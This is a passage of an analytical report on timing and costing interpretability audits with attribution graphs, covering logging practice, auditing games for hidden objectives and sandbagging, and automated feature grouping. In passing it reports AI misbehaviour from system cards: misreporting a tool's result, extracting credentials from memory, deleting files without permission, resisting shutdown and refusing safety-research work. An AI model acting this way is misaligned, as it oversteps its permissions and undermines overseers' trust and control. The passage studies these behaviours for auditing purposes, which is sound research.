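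The question should specify the prompt, the target token and what the analyst has to decide, such as whether the model identifies Texas before it names Austin. An analyst can reach and defend an answer to that question. If the question is only how the model completes the sentence, the analysis has no natural end because the analyst can always label more features.

The stopping rule needs a condition for success and a time limit. Success could mean reaching a usable explanation and running the intervention test. If the analyst hasn't succeeded by the end of a four-hour limit, they should record the analysis as "unfinished after four hours". Recording it as a four-hour analysis would understate the work, since nobody knows how much longer it would have taken.

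Someone other than the analyst should choose the prompts. Analysts who choose their own are likely to drop the ones with unreadable graphs, which makes the work look faster than it is. Time spent choosing prompts still counts as analyst time, but a team should record it separately so that it can be divided among all the chosen prompts.

### Logging the time

Timing starts when the analyst receives the prompt. The analyst notes each switch between the steps described earlier, such as labelling, grouping and running interventions. Labelling and tracing often happen together, so the simplest rule is to assign each five-minute block to whichever took more of that time.

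A team can check how accurate its time logs are by comparing them with screen recordings. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of developers' recordings by hand, to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories of activity. They analysed only 84 of those hours, after removing recordings with problems such as a gap of more than 20% between the recorded time and the time the developer had reported. Labelling in that much detail is a lot of work, but a team could do it for a few prompts.

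Computer time needs its own column. Birardi and Paulo report that their program takes 14 to 24 minutes to process one circuit on a single graphics chip. That range overlaps with the 10 to 20 minutes that Birardi gave for a partly automated first pass, so it is hard to tell how much of his figure was human work. An analyst may also read another prompt's graph while the program runs, and would count those minutes twice if the table had only one column for time.

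The log should also include abandoned attempts. METR's practice in another project shows how easily they disappear from an average. To estimate how long software tasks take people, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Some of the others were for tasks outside the study or broke its rules, but some were failures. Excluding failures makes sense for measuring how long a task takes someone who can do it. A person planning an audit needs to know the cost of each usable explanation:

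*Hours per usable explanation = hours spent on all assigned prompts ÷ number of usable explanations*

Suppose an analyst tries to explain ten prompts, succeeds on four after two hours each, and gives up on six after an hour and a half each. The total is 17 hours, or 4.25 hours per usable explanation, which is more than twice as long as a successful analysis takes.

The same METR project took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which reduces the effect of unusually long ones. For analyses of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary mean is about 3.7. The ordinary mean is better for budgeting, because multiplying it by the number of analyses gives the total hours.

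The log should record the analyst's experience, including how many graphs they have read, how well they know the model, and whether they have seen a published circuit for a similar prompt. An analyst who has studied the Dallas circuit will probably take less time on the same question about Oakland than one who has not. Without this information, a reader could attribute time saved through practice to a better tool.

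### Using two analysts

At least two analysts should work on the same graph without seeing each other's notes. If one takes an hour and the other takes three, neither figure alone is a good estimate of how long the prompt takes to explain.

The team can also compare which features the two analysts kept. A simple measure is the number of features both kept divided by the number either kept. If each keeps 20 features and they share 15, the result is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. A low value suggests that the team should compare the analysts' explanations closely, though it doesn't prove that either analyst is wrong.

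The same analyst can't explain a prompt with both tools, because they would already know the answer the second time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same problem in tests of human auditors. A comparison of two tools therefore needs at least two prompts. The first analyst uses the new tool on prompt A and the old one on prompt B, and the second does the reverse. This balances out a faster analyst or a harder prompt, although the team would need many more pairs to distinguish a modest reduction in time from chance.

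### Scoring the explanation

An analyst can save time by accepting the first plausible explanation. To detect this, someone else should choose a set of interventions before the analysis begins, run them on the original model and hide the results. When the timed analysis ends, the analyst uses the finished explanation to predict each result. The analyst must not run these interventions during the analysis, since that would reveal the results.

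Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply a similar method to explanations of model behaviour, but change the prompt instead of features. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread code that generated random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

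Karvonen and colleagues use such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims come from edits that the investigator had thought promising, so they are hard to dismiss. A set of held-out interventions needs the same mixture, because if every intervention changed the output, an analyst could get full marks by always predicting a change.

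These predictions also need a baseline. On the Dallas prompt, someone who has never opened the graph might guess that suppressing "Texas" makes "Austin" less likely. A second person should make the same predictions from the prompt and a description of each intervention, without seeing the graph or the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that three interpretability tools, all useful in earlier audits, gave an AI agent no advantage over reading the conversation alone. None of the tools was an attribution graph, so the result does not mean that graphs are uninformative, but it is a reason to measure what a graph adds.

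The team should then report the score next to the hours, because an explanation that took one hour but predicts no better than the baseline has not saved any time.

### Auditing games and their clocks

The closest measurements come from auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave human research teams a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret.

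Anthropic later had an AI agent play the same game, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. At 13%, one success takes almost eight runs on average, so timing only the successful run would miss most of the work.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) limited a human team to 40, 160 and 80 person-hours in successive rounds, counted from when the team received the models and excluding preparation. Because these figures are limits, they don't show how quickly a team can reach an answer.

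In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set their limit in tokens. Their AI agent could generate 25,000 tokens while investigating a model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools, across 56 models. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58%. A token limit is easy to repeat exactly, but this one doesn't count the text the agent's tools return. Reading is probably the largest part of a human analyst's work, so the token count can't be converted into analyst hours.

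In another of its games, Anthropic asked a human auditor working with an AI agent to judge which of five models were saboteurs. A record of the time spent would need separate entries for the person and the agent.

Auditors in these games look for a fact about a model and can try as many prompts as they like. They may find a hidden goal just by talking to the model, without learning how it produces any particular token, so their hours are a poor estimate of how long circuit analysis takes. The rules of the games are more useful, particularly the fixed time limit, the defined start time and the use of a judge who isn't the auditor.

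In their 2025 landscape report, Lindsey and colleagues proposed games closer to circuit analysis, which would compare tools by the time taken to go from observing a new behaviour to finding and validating a correct hypothesis. They left open how to formalise the measurement. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as correct, because nobody planted the mechanism and so nobody knows the answer in advance. Testing how well a hypothesis predicts the results of held-out interventions is a reasonable substitute, although two different hypotheses could score equally well.

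Karvonen and colleagues' automated pipeline does much of the same work. It flags an unexpected behaviour, runs 5 to 15 experiments and has an independent judge review the evidence, for about $1 to $2 in model fees. But it explains which parts of a prompt matter, not what happens inside the model, and the researchers think many of its explanations are partly wrong.

### A sample log sheet

The log below records an invented analysis. The analyst first guessed that the model goes straight from "Oakland" to "Sacramento". If so, suppressing the California features should have made little difference, but the model stopped answering "Sacramento". The analyst went back to the graph, read more features and tested a second hypothesis. If the log covered only the successful hypothesis, the analysis would seem to have taken 75 minutes instead of 190.

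The team fills in the first part before the clock starts:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2 2B |
| Prompt | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" |
| Target token | "Sacramento" |
| Question | Does the model identify California before naming the capital? |
| Stopping rule | Written account and one successful prediction of an intervention, or 240 minutes |
| Analyst's experience | 25 graphs read, 10 of them on this model; has seen the Dallas circuit |
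| Held-out interventions | 10, chosen and run by a colleague |

The analyst records the time during the work:

| Step | First hypothesis, invented minutes | Second hypothesis, invented minutes | Computer time, invented minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the graph and setting the threshold | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Labelling | 55 | 20 | 0 |
| Grouping | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Tracing and forming the hypothesis | 20 | 15 | 0 |
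| Interventions | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Writing up | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **115** | **75** | **10** |

The colleague adds the results afterwards:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Usable explanation after 190 analyst minutes; first hypothesis abandoned |
| Features read and kept | 150 read, 24 kept |
| Held-out predictions correct | 8 of 10 |
| Baseline without the graph | 5 of 10 |
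| Second analyst, same graph | 145 minutes, 7 of 10 correct |
| Overlap in features kept | 0.5 |

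## Projecting the cost of an audit

An audit of a frontier model would need many usable explanations, and most attempts to produce one probably fail. Anthropic's researchers estimated a one-in-four success rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rate for a newer model. The projections below use that rate and the commonly repeated figure of two hours per prompt. The other inputs are assumptions, so the totals show how analyst hours grow with the size of an audit, but they don't predict how many hours a real audit would take.

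### The cost of failed attempts

Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *h_s* the hours a successful attempt takes and *h_f* the hours a failed one takes. An analyst needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success. One of those attempts is the success itself, which leaves (1 − *p*)/*p* failures to pay for:

*Hours per usable explanation = h_s + ((1 − p)/p) × h_f*

At a success rate of one in four, each success comes with three failures. If every attempt takes two hours, a usable explanation requires 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 hours. If the analyst drops each failure after 30 minutes, it requires 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 hours.

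Two hours is probably optimistic for a successful analysis. The figure may come from Lindsey and colleagues' paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they write that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. They don't say how long they spent on prompts where the method failed, so both values for a failure are assumptions.

They also write that key mechanisms can "pop out in under ten minutes" to a trained eye, which suggests that an analyst might recognise a hopeless graph early. Giving up early would discard some graphs that more effort would have explained. If a 30-minute limit cut the success rate from 25% to 20%, a usable explanation would take four hours instead of the original eight. The limit saves time as long as more than one attempt in 13 succeeds.

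The formula assumes that an analyst can replace a failed prompt with another that has the same chance of success. But prompts that test the same behaviour may all fail for the same reason, for example because the behaviour depends on attention. Suppose attempts succeed half the time for half of the behaviours and never for the rest. The overall success rate is still 25%, but explanations take four hours each for the first half of the behaviours and can't be produced for the others, however long the analyst works.

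It can also be hard to tell whether an attempt has failed. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, an auditor would not know whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder lacked the features that would have shown it.

### From one explanation to a whole audit

The total cost of an audit is the hours per usable explanation multiplied by the number of explanations:

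*Total hours = behaviours × explained prompts per behaviour × target tokens per prompt × hours per usable explanation*

An audit of 100 behaviours, with ten explained prompts for each and one target token per prompt, needs 1,000 usable explanations. At eight hours each, that is 8,000 hours, or 4.4 person-years of 1,800 hours. With ten target tokens per prompt, the total is 80,000 hours, or 44 person-years.

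The larger total is probably too high, because graphs for different tokens of the same text share many features. If each token after the first took half as long, the audit would take 44,000 hours, or 24 person-years. But neither total includes time spent choosing prompts or comparing the ten explanations of each behaviour. Having a second analyst repeat every analysis would double the hours.

One prompt per behaviour is too few to show how a model usually behaves. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in a certain context but may not operate elsewhere. Even ten prompts leave a good deal of doubt, because a mechanism that the model uses on only 74% of similar prompts would still appear in all ten of a random sample about 5% of the time.

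The ten explained prompts would also be a biased sample. At a success rate of one in four, an analyst has to try about 40 prompts to explain ten, and those ten are the ones the tools handle well. The model might use a different mechanism on the other 30. Spending more hours on new prompts would not remove this bias, because the tools would keep failing on the same kinds of prompt.

### The time available before a release

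An analyst who works only on the audit for eight 40-hour weeks contributes 320 hours. Finishing the 8,000-hour audit in eight weeks takes 25 analysts, and the version with ten tokens per prompt takes 250.

Eight weeks is close to a recent interval between frontier models. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 begins on 6 February, and the *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, 60 days later. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, not to the general public. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the first card, says Anthropic's models usually come a month or two apart and argues that this leaves too little time for testing.

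An audit can't use the whole interval because it can't begin until there is a model to examine. Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the date on the card. Completing 8,000 hours of analysis in six weeks would take 34 analysts. Before internal use began, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. In those 24 hours, one analyst working a normal day could expect to finish about one usable explanation.

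Another drawback of starting early is that the model keeps changing during training. Anthropic examined the internals of several early versions of Mythos Preview and cautions that the behaviours it found may not fully represent those of the final model. The trained tools may still work after such changes, since Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of Opus 4.6 and found that it worked about as well on others. An analyst would still have to check whether an explanation from February held for the model released in April.

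Outside auditors get less time. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 over three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of misalignment, received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found that the model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested, decided that useful evidence would require substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Neither organisation was attempting circuit analysis, but an outside team that did would probably face similar deadlines. In three eight-hour days, an analyst could produce about three usable explanations, so the team would need more than 330 analysts to produce 1,000.

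### Searching for a rare behaviour

The audit above assumes that someone already has a list of behaviours to explain. An auditor may instead want to find something that nobody has noticed, such as a hidden motive that affects only a few answers. One way is to draw prompts at random and read a graph for each. If the behaviour occurs on a share *r* of prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* prompts is:

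*Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Reading 3,000 graphs at two hours each takes 6,000 hours, or 3.3 person-years. A behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts and hours.

Analysts can recognise the behaviour only if they understand a graph in which it appears. If they can make sense of only a quarter of the graphs, the chance that the behaviour appears in at least one they understand is about 53%. Raising this chance to 95% takes about 12,000 prompts and 24,000 analyst hours.

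A rate of one in 1,000 is realistic. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic monitored features related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be in a test. One class of these features was active for a genuine reason on about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. These cases led Anthropic to several kinds of training task that made the model suspect a test, including tasks it had come to believe were impossible. A program did the monitoring, so nobody had to read thousands of graphs to find these cases.

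Random sampling also works only if the sample includes the situations in which the behaviour occurs. In its assessment of Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident nobody would catch it. Three thousand ordinary prompts might include none of these situations.

Anthropic instructed Mythos Preview to take an action 1% of the time and ran 4,000 trials in each of five settings. The model took the action twice when given a random identifier, 18 times when given a known method for producing randomness, and never in the other three settings. This suggests that deliberate behaviour depends more on the situation than on chance, since a model that can't easily choose at random is more likely to misbehave in response to something in the prompt. If so, an auditor would do better to vary the situations than to read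 more graphs of similar ones.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the audit of 100 behaviours. All the totals are projections.

| Assumption changed | Hours per usable explanation | Total hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8,000 | 4.4 |
| A success takes 1 hour | 7 | 7,000 | 3.9 |
| A success takes 4 hours | 10 | 10,000 | 5.6 |
| Failures stop after 30 minutes | 3.5 | 3,500 | 1.9 |
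| Half of attempts succeed | 4 | 4,000 | 2.2 |
| One attempt in ten succeeds | 20 | 20,000 | 11 |
| Ten target tokens per prompt | 8 | 80,000 | 44 |
| 1,000 target tokens per prompt | 8 | 8,000,000 | 4,444 |

Six of the eight hours go to failed analyses, so halving the time for a successful one saves only an eighth of the total. A tool that helped analysts recognise bad graphs quickly would save more time than one that only sped up the analysis of good graphs. A better transcoder might help even more by raising the success rate.

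The number of target tokens has the largest effect on the total because it has by far the widest range. Doubling the number of behaviours or prompts also doubles the total, but an auditor can set those numbers in advance, while the number of tokens that need an explanation depends on what the model writes.

### Long reasoning and larger graphs

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Opus 4.6 does so on most queries at its default setting. Explaining every token of one 1,000-token reasoning trace would take 8,000 hours, as much as the whole audit of 100 behaviours.

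Explaining only the final answer would often miss the important part, because a model takes everything it has already written as input when it generates a token. A graph for the answer might therefore lead back to a number in the reasoning trace without showing where that number came from. The analyst would need another graph for the number, and perhaps more for the steps before it.

Most tokens in a trace probably don't need an explanation, since many only complete a word or a phrase. If 50 tokens in each trace mattered, one trace would take 400 hours, and an audit of 1,000 traces would take 400,000 hours, or 222 person-years. The analyst would also have to identify those 50 tokens in each trace.

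These estimates assume that every graph takes as long as one for a short prompt, which is unlikely. At about 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 features. If pruning removes 90% of them, 200 remain, and reading them takes 100 minutes at the 30 seconds per feature assumed earlier. At the same rates, a 2,000-token text would leave 20,000 features, which would take about 167 hours to read.

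The real increase may well be smaller. Lindsey and colleagues found that pruned graphs often keep features from every layer at the last token, but only early-layer features at earlier tokens. Extra text would then add fewer features than assumed here.

Longer texts may also lower the success rate, because they give the model more places to attend to and the graphs don't explain why it attends where it does. Lindsey and colleagues also say in their 2025 landscape report that error nodes are often too common for analysts to trace the important circuits. The one-in-four rate came from mostly short prompts and could be much lower for long reasoning.

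Researchers sometimes avoid long prompts. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which tries to infer from attribution graphs whether code written by a model is correct, skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters, or roughly 100 words of English. It also capped each graph at 8,192 features to limit memory use. Even though the study used a small model, Gemma-2 2B, reading one graph at the cap would take 68 hours at 30 seconds per feature. Nobody seems to have reported how long people take to explain prompts beyond such limits, so the two-hour figure could be far off for those prompts.

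### What developers examine in practice

Anthropic's two system cards describe investigations far smaller than the projected audit. The company uses internal methods mainly to understand particular behaviours that other tests have already found.

One of these investigations used an attribution graph. In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the result of a software tool. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user.

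The graph suggested a more innocent cause, which was that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result outcompeted the tool's 492. After the model answered, however, features for deception and false information became active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and it described the response as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model had not changed the answer to deceive, but had afterwards recognised that its report was misleading.

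An auditor would want this kind of explanation, because no one could tell a lie from a mistake by looking at the output alone. But the graph left part of the question open, and Anthropic needed other methods to answer it. Anthropic's account of the case doesn't say how many hours the investigation took. Anthropic says it applied the graph method to "some transcripts of interest", but its description of the method doesn't say how many.

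For other questions, Anthropic chose methods that don't require anyone to read a graph. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. The company ran an activation oracle on every token of five such transcripts and searched the oracle's descriptions for key words. The model had represented the other language long before writing in it. In one example, the user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 AM, and the model had inferred that the user was Russian.

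These numbers are tiny compared with those in Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 drew on about 2,400 automated investigations, in which another Claude model conducted conversations and scored the results. At two hours per graph, an analyst would need 4,800 hours to read one graph for each investigation.

Two months later, Anthropic's list of recurring internal methods for Mythos Preview left out attribution graphs. It included sparse autoencoder features, activation steering, vectors that represent emotions or personality traits, and the activation oracle under a new name. The team may have used graphs without listing them, but it evidently relied on other tools for the main investigations.

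| Model | Question | Internal methods described | Cases presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Did it misreport a tool's result in order to deceive? | Attribution graph, features, activation oracle | 1 transcript |
| Opus 4.6 | When did it infer the user's language? | Activation oracle, with a feature in one case | 5 transcripts |
| Opus 4.6 | Why did it refuse to help with safety research? | Features, activation oracle | 1 representative example |
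| Mythos Preview | Did it know that its aggressive actions were unsafe? | Features, activation oracle under its new name | 2 sessions |
| Mythos Preview | What was active during suspicious training episodes? | Features | 3 examples out of many |

In one of the two aggressive sessions, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was somewhat aware of the danger. It could only speculate that the model's drive to complete the task had outweighed the risk, because active features show which concepts are present but not how one led to another.

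Anthropic found causes another way, by collecting real sessions in which the model had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files, and cutting each one off just before the action. The model then continued from that point while the team strengthened or weakened particular vectors. Strengthening vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. This shows what makes the behaviour more likely across many sessions, but not every step that led to any one action. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to reduce the behaviour, and each added session requires little extra reading.

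Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved towards simpler methods. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had turned from fully reverse-engineering models to work that it could test on current ones. He pointed out that simple steering had worked better than complex methods in Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model.

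Nanda gave an example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Researchers outside DeepMind had shown that some models resisted being shut down while they worked through maths problems, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. A colleague of Nanda's read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared. The team ended the investigation there, without examining the models' internals.

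### Selecting the cases

These examples support an objection to the 8,000-hour projection, which assumes that an audit must explain 100 behaviours ten times each. An audit can instead use quick tests to find the few outputs that look dangerous, and save circuit analysis for the ones that simpler methods can't explain. Fifty usable explanations at eight hours each would take 400 hours, which two analysts could finish in five weeks.

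An audit would probably work this way, but the 50 cases have to be selected somehow, and the selection will miss some that matter. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training shows one way to select cases. The team chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). A program then flagged each sampled transcript where one of these features was more active than on 99% of a comparison set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, the team removed the uninteresting ones, and people read the most concerning transcripts.

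Flagging alone would not have reduced the work enough. If a team sampled 100,000 transcripts that resembled the comparison set, a single feature would flag about 1,000 of them, and explaining one token in each would again take 8,000 hours. The clustering makes the number manageable, but a serious case might be in a cluster that looks harmless. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* filtered graphs instead of transcripts, reducing 1,000 graphs to ten for people to read.

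The program would not flag a transcript in which a model misbehaved without activating any feature on the list. Anthropic built the list from concepts it already considered worrying and features it had noticed in earlier investigations. Wiblin raised a broader version of this problem with Nanda, suggesting that even if researchers understood 90% of what a model does, deception could be in the remaining 10%. Nanda thinks no method will find deception with complete reliability, but that a moderately reliable one would still be very useful.

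Using one Claude model to select evidence about another adds a risk, and the commentary on the Opus 4.6 card objects to how much of the evaluation works this way. Anthropic has tested for one form of bias by asking Claude models to score the same kind of transcript from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour, sometimes saying that Claude had written it and sometimes that another company's model had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably better scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. The Opus results are reassuring about deliberate or careless favouritism, but these models could still share blind spots with the model they judge.

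Circuit analysis can't make up for poor selection, since analysts never see the cases that the earlier tests miss. It can also miss problems in the cases analysts do examine. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method was very likely to overlook important safety-relevant computation, and that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

Failed attempts are also harder to work around when the cases are selected. In the larger audit, an analyst who can't explain one prompt can move on to another, but an analyst investigating why a model tried to steal credentials has to explain that event. At a success rate of one in four, one two-hour attempt at each of 50 selected cases would take 100 hours and leave about 37 unexplained. The analyst could try reworded versions of the remaining prompts, but would then have to show that the model behaves the same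 way, for the same reason, as it did on the originals.

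## Automating the labelling and grouping of features

Three programs from 2026 label and group features automatically, and on simple factual prompts their groups perform about as well as the ones people make. One program uses written descriptions of the features, another uses how the features respond to test prompts, and the third uses what activates them and how they affect the output. Their developers have not reported how much analyst time the programs save.

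### Grouping by description

The simplest of the three comes from Patel, Zhang and Hu in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. For each feature, they give GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, five texts that strongly activate the feature and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses most, which is much of what an analyst would read. GPT-5 mini then writes a short description, which starts with "say" if the feature promotes a word.

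GPT-5 mini then groups the features using only these descriptions, the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens. It does this in three passes:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and sorts the features into them.
2. It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50 and adds each feature to an existing group or leaves it out. It may create a new group, but only rarely.
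3. It reviews the result, merging groups that mean the same thing, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

The instructions specify judgements that an analyst would otherwise make. On the Dallas prompt, for example, features for neighbouring southern states can share a group, but Texas needs its own. Features that represent a word must be in a different group from features that promote it. Features for grammar and punctuation are normally left ungrouped.

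Some rules deal with misleading descriptions. One feature in the Dallas graph was labelled "capital (economics)" because its example texts were about loans and markets, although the prompt is about a capital city. In the third pass, the language model puts features for such unrelated meanings in one group marked "general".

To compare these groups with human ones, Patel, Zhang and Hu used the 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. A language model first wrote a description of each group, whether a person or the program had made it. Two tests then measured how well the description fitted the group's members:

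- **Feature detection:** a language model reads ten feature descriptions and picks the one that belongs to the group. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.
- **Text detection:** it reads ten texts and picks the five that activate features in the group. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Groups made by | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
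| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Program, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Program, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random selection | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

People and the program score almost the same on text detection. The program scores much higher on feature detection, but that test favours it because the program groups features by their descriptions and the test checks whether those descriptions match. A person might group two features because they play the same role in the graph, even if their descriptions have little in common. The scores are also a poor measure of whether a group explains anything, since the program's groups for addition problems scored well without showing how the model adds.

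The choice of judge made little difference. The program still scored higher on feature detection when Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5 mini, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the human groups scored slightly higher on text detection, at 72.0% to 70.9%.

Giving the program more features mostly makes its groups larger. Running it on the full graph instead of the 50 most influential features increases the number of features grouped almost eightfold, but the number of groups rises only from about seven to eight. An analyst who only wants to know which concepts are present may therefore lose little by running the program on the top 50.

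Some of the program's groups were more specific than the human ones. For a French prompt asking for the season after spring, the program made a "say summer" group, while the human annotators had a broader group for seasons and times of year. On a French prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the program found a "say football" group competing with the correct answer.

### The two-hop test and its cost

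To test whether the program finds a step that matters, which the detection scores don't measure, Patel, Zhang and Hu ran it on their 100 questions about state and national capitals. It produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. Only two of the other three graphs contained features that it could have found.

Switching off one of these feature groups in the original model, Gemma-2 2B, made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made that answer more likely. This held both for questions the model normally got right and for those it got wrong.

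This is good evidence that the program can find an intermediate step, at least when the step is a familiar place name. But the researchers knew which name to look for on each prompt. An analyst with an unfamiliar prompt gets a list of named groups and has to work out which ones form the mechanism.

The program works less well on raw neurons than on transcoder features. On the same 100 prompts, it grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of neurons, probably because many neurons don't match a clear concept. For the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

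Annotating a graph with a language model costs about $0.05 for 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for about 585 features, or roughly a tenth of a cent per feature in both cases. Most of the tokens are input. A dense graph takes about 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens.

At these prices, 1,000 dense graphs would cost $600. Annotating them by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, at the one to two hours per graph quoted in the paper. Even if the program saved only 1% of that time, it would cost $30 to $60 per hour saved, so its price is unlikely to stop a team from using it.

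The $600 and the hours don't cover the same work, however. The one to two hours probably include working out the overall picture in a graph, whereas the program returns only named groups, with no account of how they produce the answer. It doesn't use the connections between features, or each feature's layer and position in the prompt. A person still has to choose the prompt and the pruning threshold, trace the paths between groups, form a hypothesis and test it.

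### Grouping by response to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo use a language model only to write test prompts, which they call probe prompts, and use fixed rules for the rest. The model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short, similarly worded sentences about them. For Dallas, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

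The program runs each sentence through the model and records where every feature in the graph is most active. It then summarises each feature in a few numbers, such as how often the feature peaks on the same word and how far its activity spreads across the sentence. Birardi and Paulo call this summary a cross-prompt activation signature.

The program then checks each signature against four rules in a fixed order and assigns the role given by the first rule that fits:

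| Role | Main condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detects one word | Peaks on a single token, the same one in at least 80% of test prompts | Active only on "iPhone" |
| Promotes a word | Peaks almost entirely on function words, such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Active on "is" where "founder" should follow |
| Marks a relationship | Activity spreads over much of the sentence | Active on most words in sentences about capitals |
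| Represents a concept | Peaks mainly on content words, or is in an early layer | Active on "Edward", "Hopper" and the painting "Nighthawks" |

The program names each feature after the content word on which the feature is most active. If a feature promotes a word, the program looks for the probable word up to seven tokens away. It groups features that have the same role and name, and leaves out those that fit no rule or behave inconsistently across the test prompts.

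Fixed rules let an analyst check every decision. If a feature is in the wrong group, the analyst can see which threshold put it there and change the threshold or move the feature. But someone has to choose the thresholds first. Birardi and Paulo adjusted them on a small set of trial circuits and then kept them fixed for the main experiments.

Moving any one of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features, which means few features are close to a boundary. It is less clear whether four is the right number of roles. When Birardi and Paulo used standard clustering methods to set the number of groups, they got between 8 and 13. The word-detector group in particular seems to combine two kinds of feature.

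The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words. On a French prompt, the program gave incoherent results until the researchers added French words to the list. An analyst working in another language would need to add words from that language and check that the change worked.

### How well the fixed rules do

On the Dallas graph, the program's eight groups, which include "Texas", "Dallas" and "Say (Austin)", scored higher than the human annotation on completeness (0.83 against 0.70) and replacement (0.53 against 0.30). But they contain about 22 times as many features, so the scores show that the program covers more of the graph but don't show that it sorts features better than a person.

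Birardi and Paulo ran a fairer comparison, in which they tried to make the model answer "Austin" for each of the other 49 states. The program's Dallas groups succeeded for 40 states, the human groups for 38, and the shuffled labels for none.

A difference of two states is too small to matter. The human groups used far fewer features, with an average of 4 amplified at a time against 96.5 for the program's, and they usually worked at lower strengths. The people who made them evidently picked features that carried a lot of the relevant information. The two sets of groups also succeeded on somewhat different states. For example, only the human groups worked for Missouri and North Dakota, and only the program's worked for Colorado.

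The other 49 states have no human annotations, and the program chose which of their features to suppress in both cases, so nobody knows how a fully manual version would have done.

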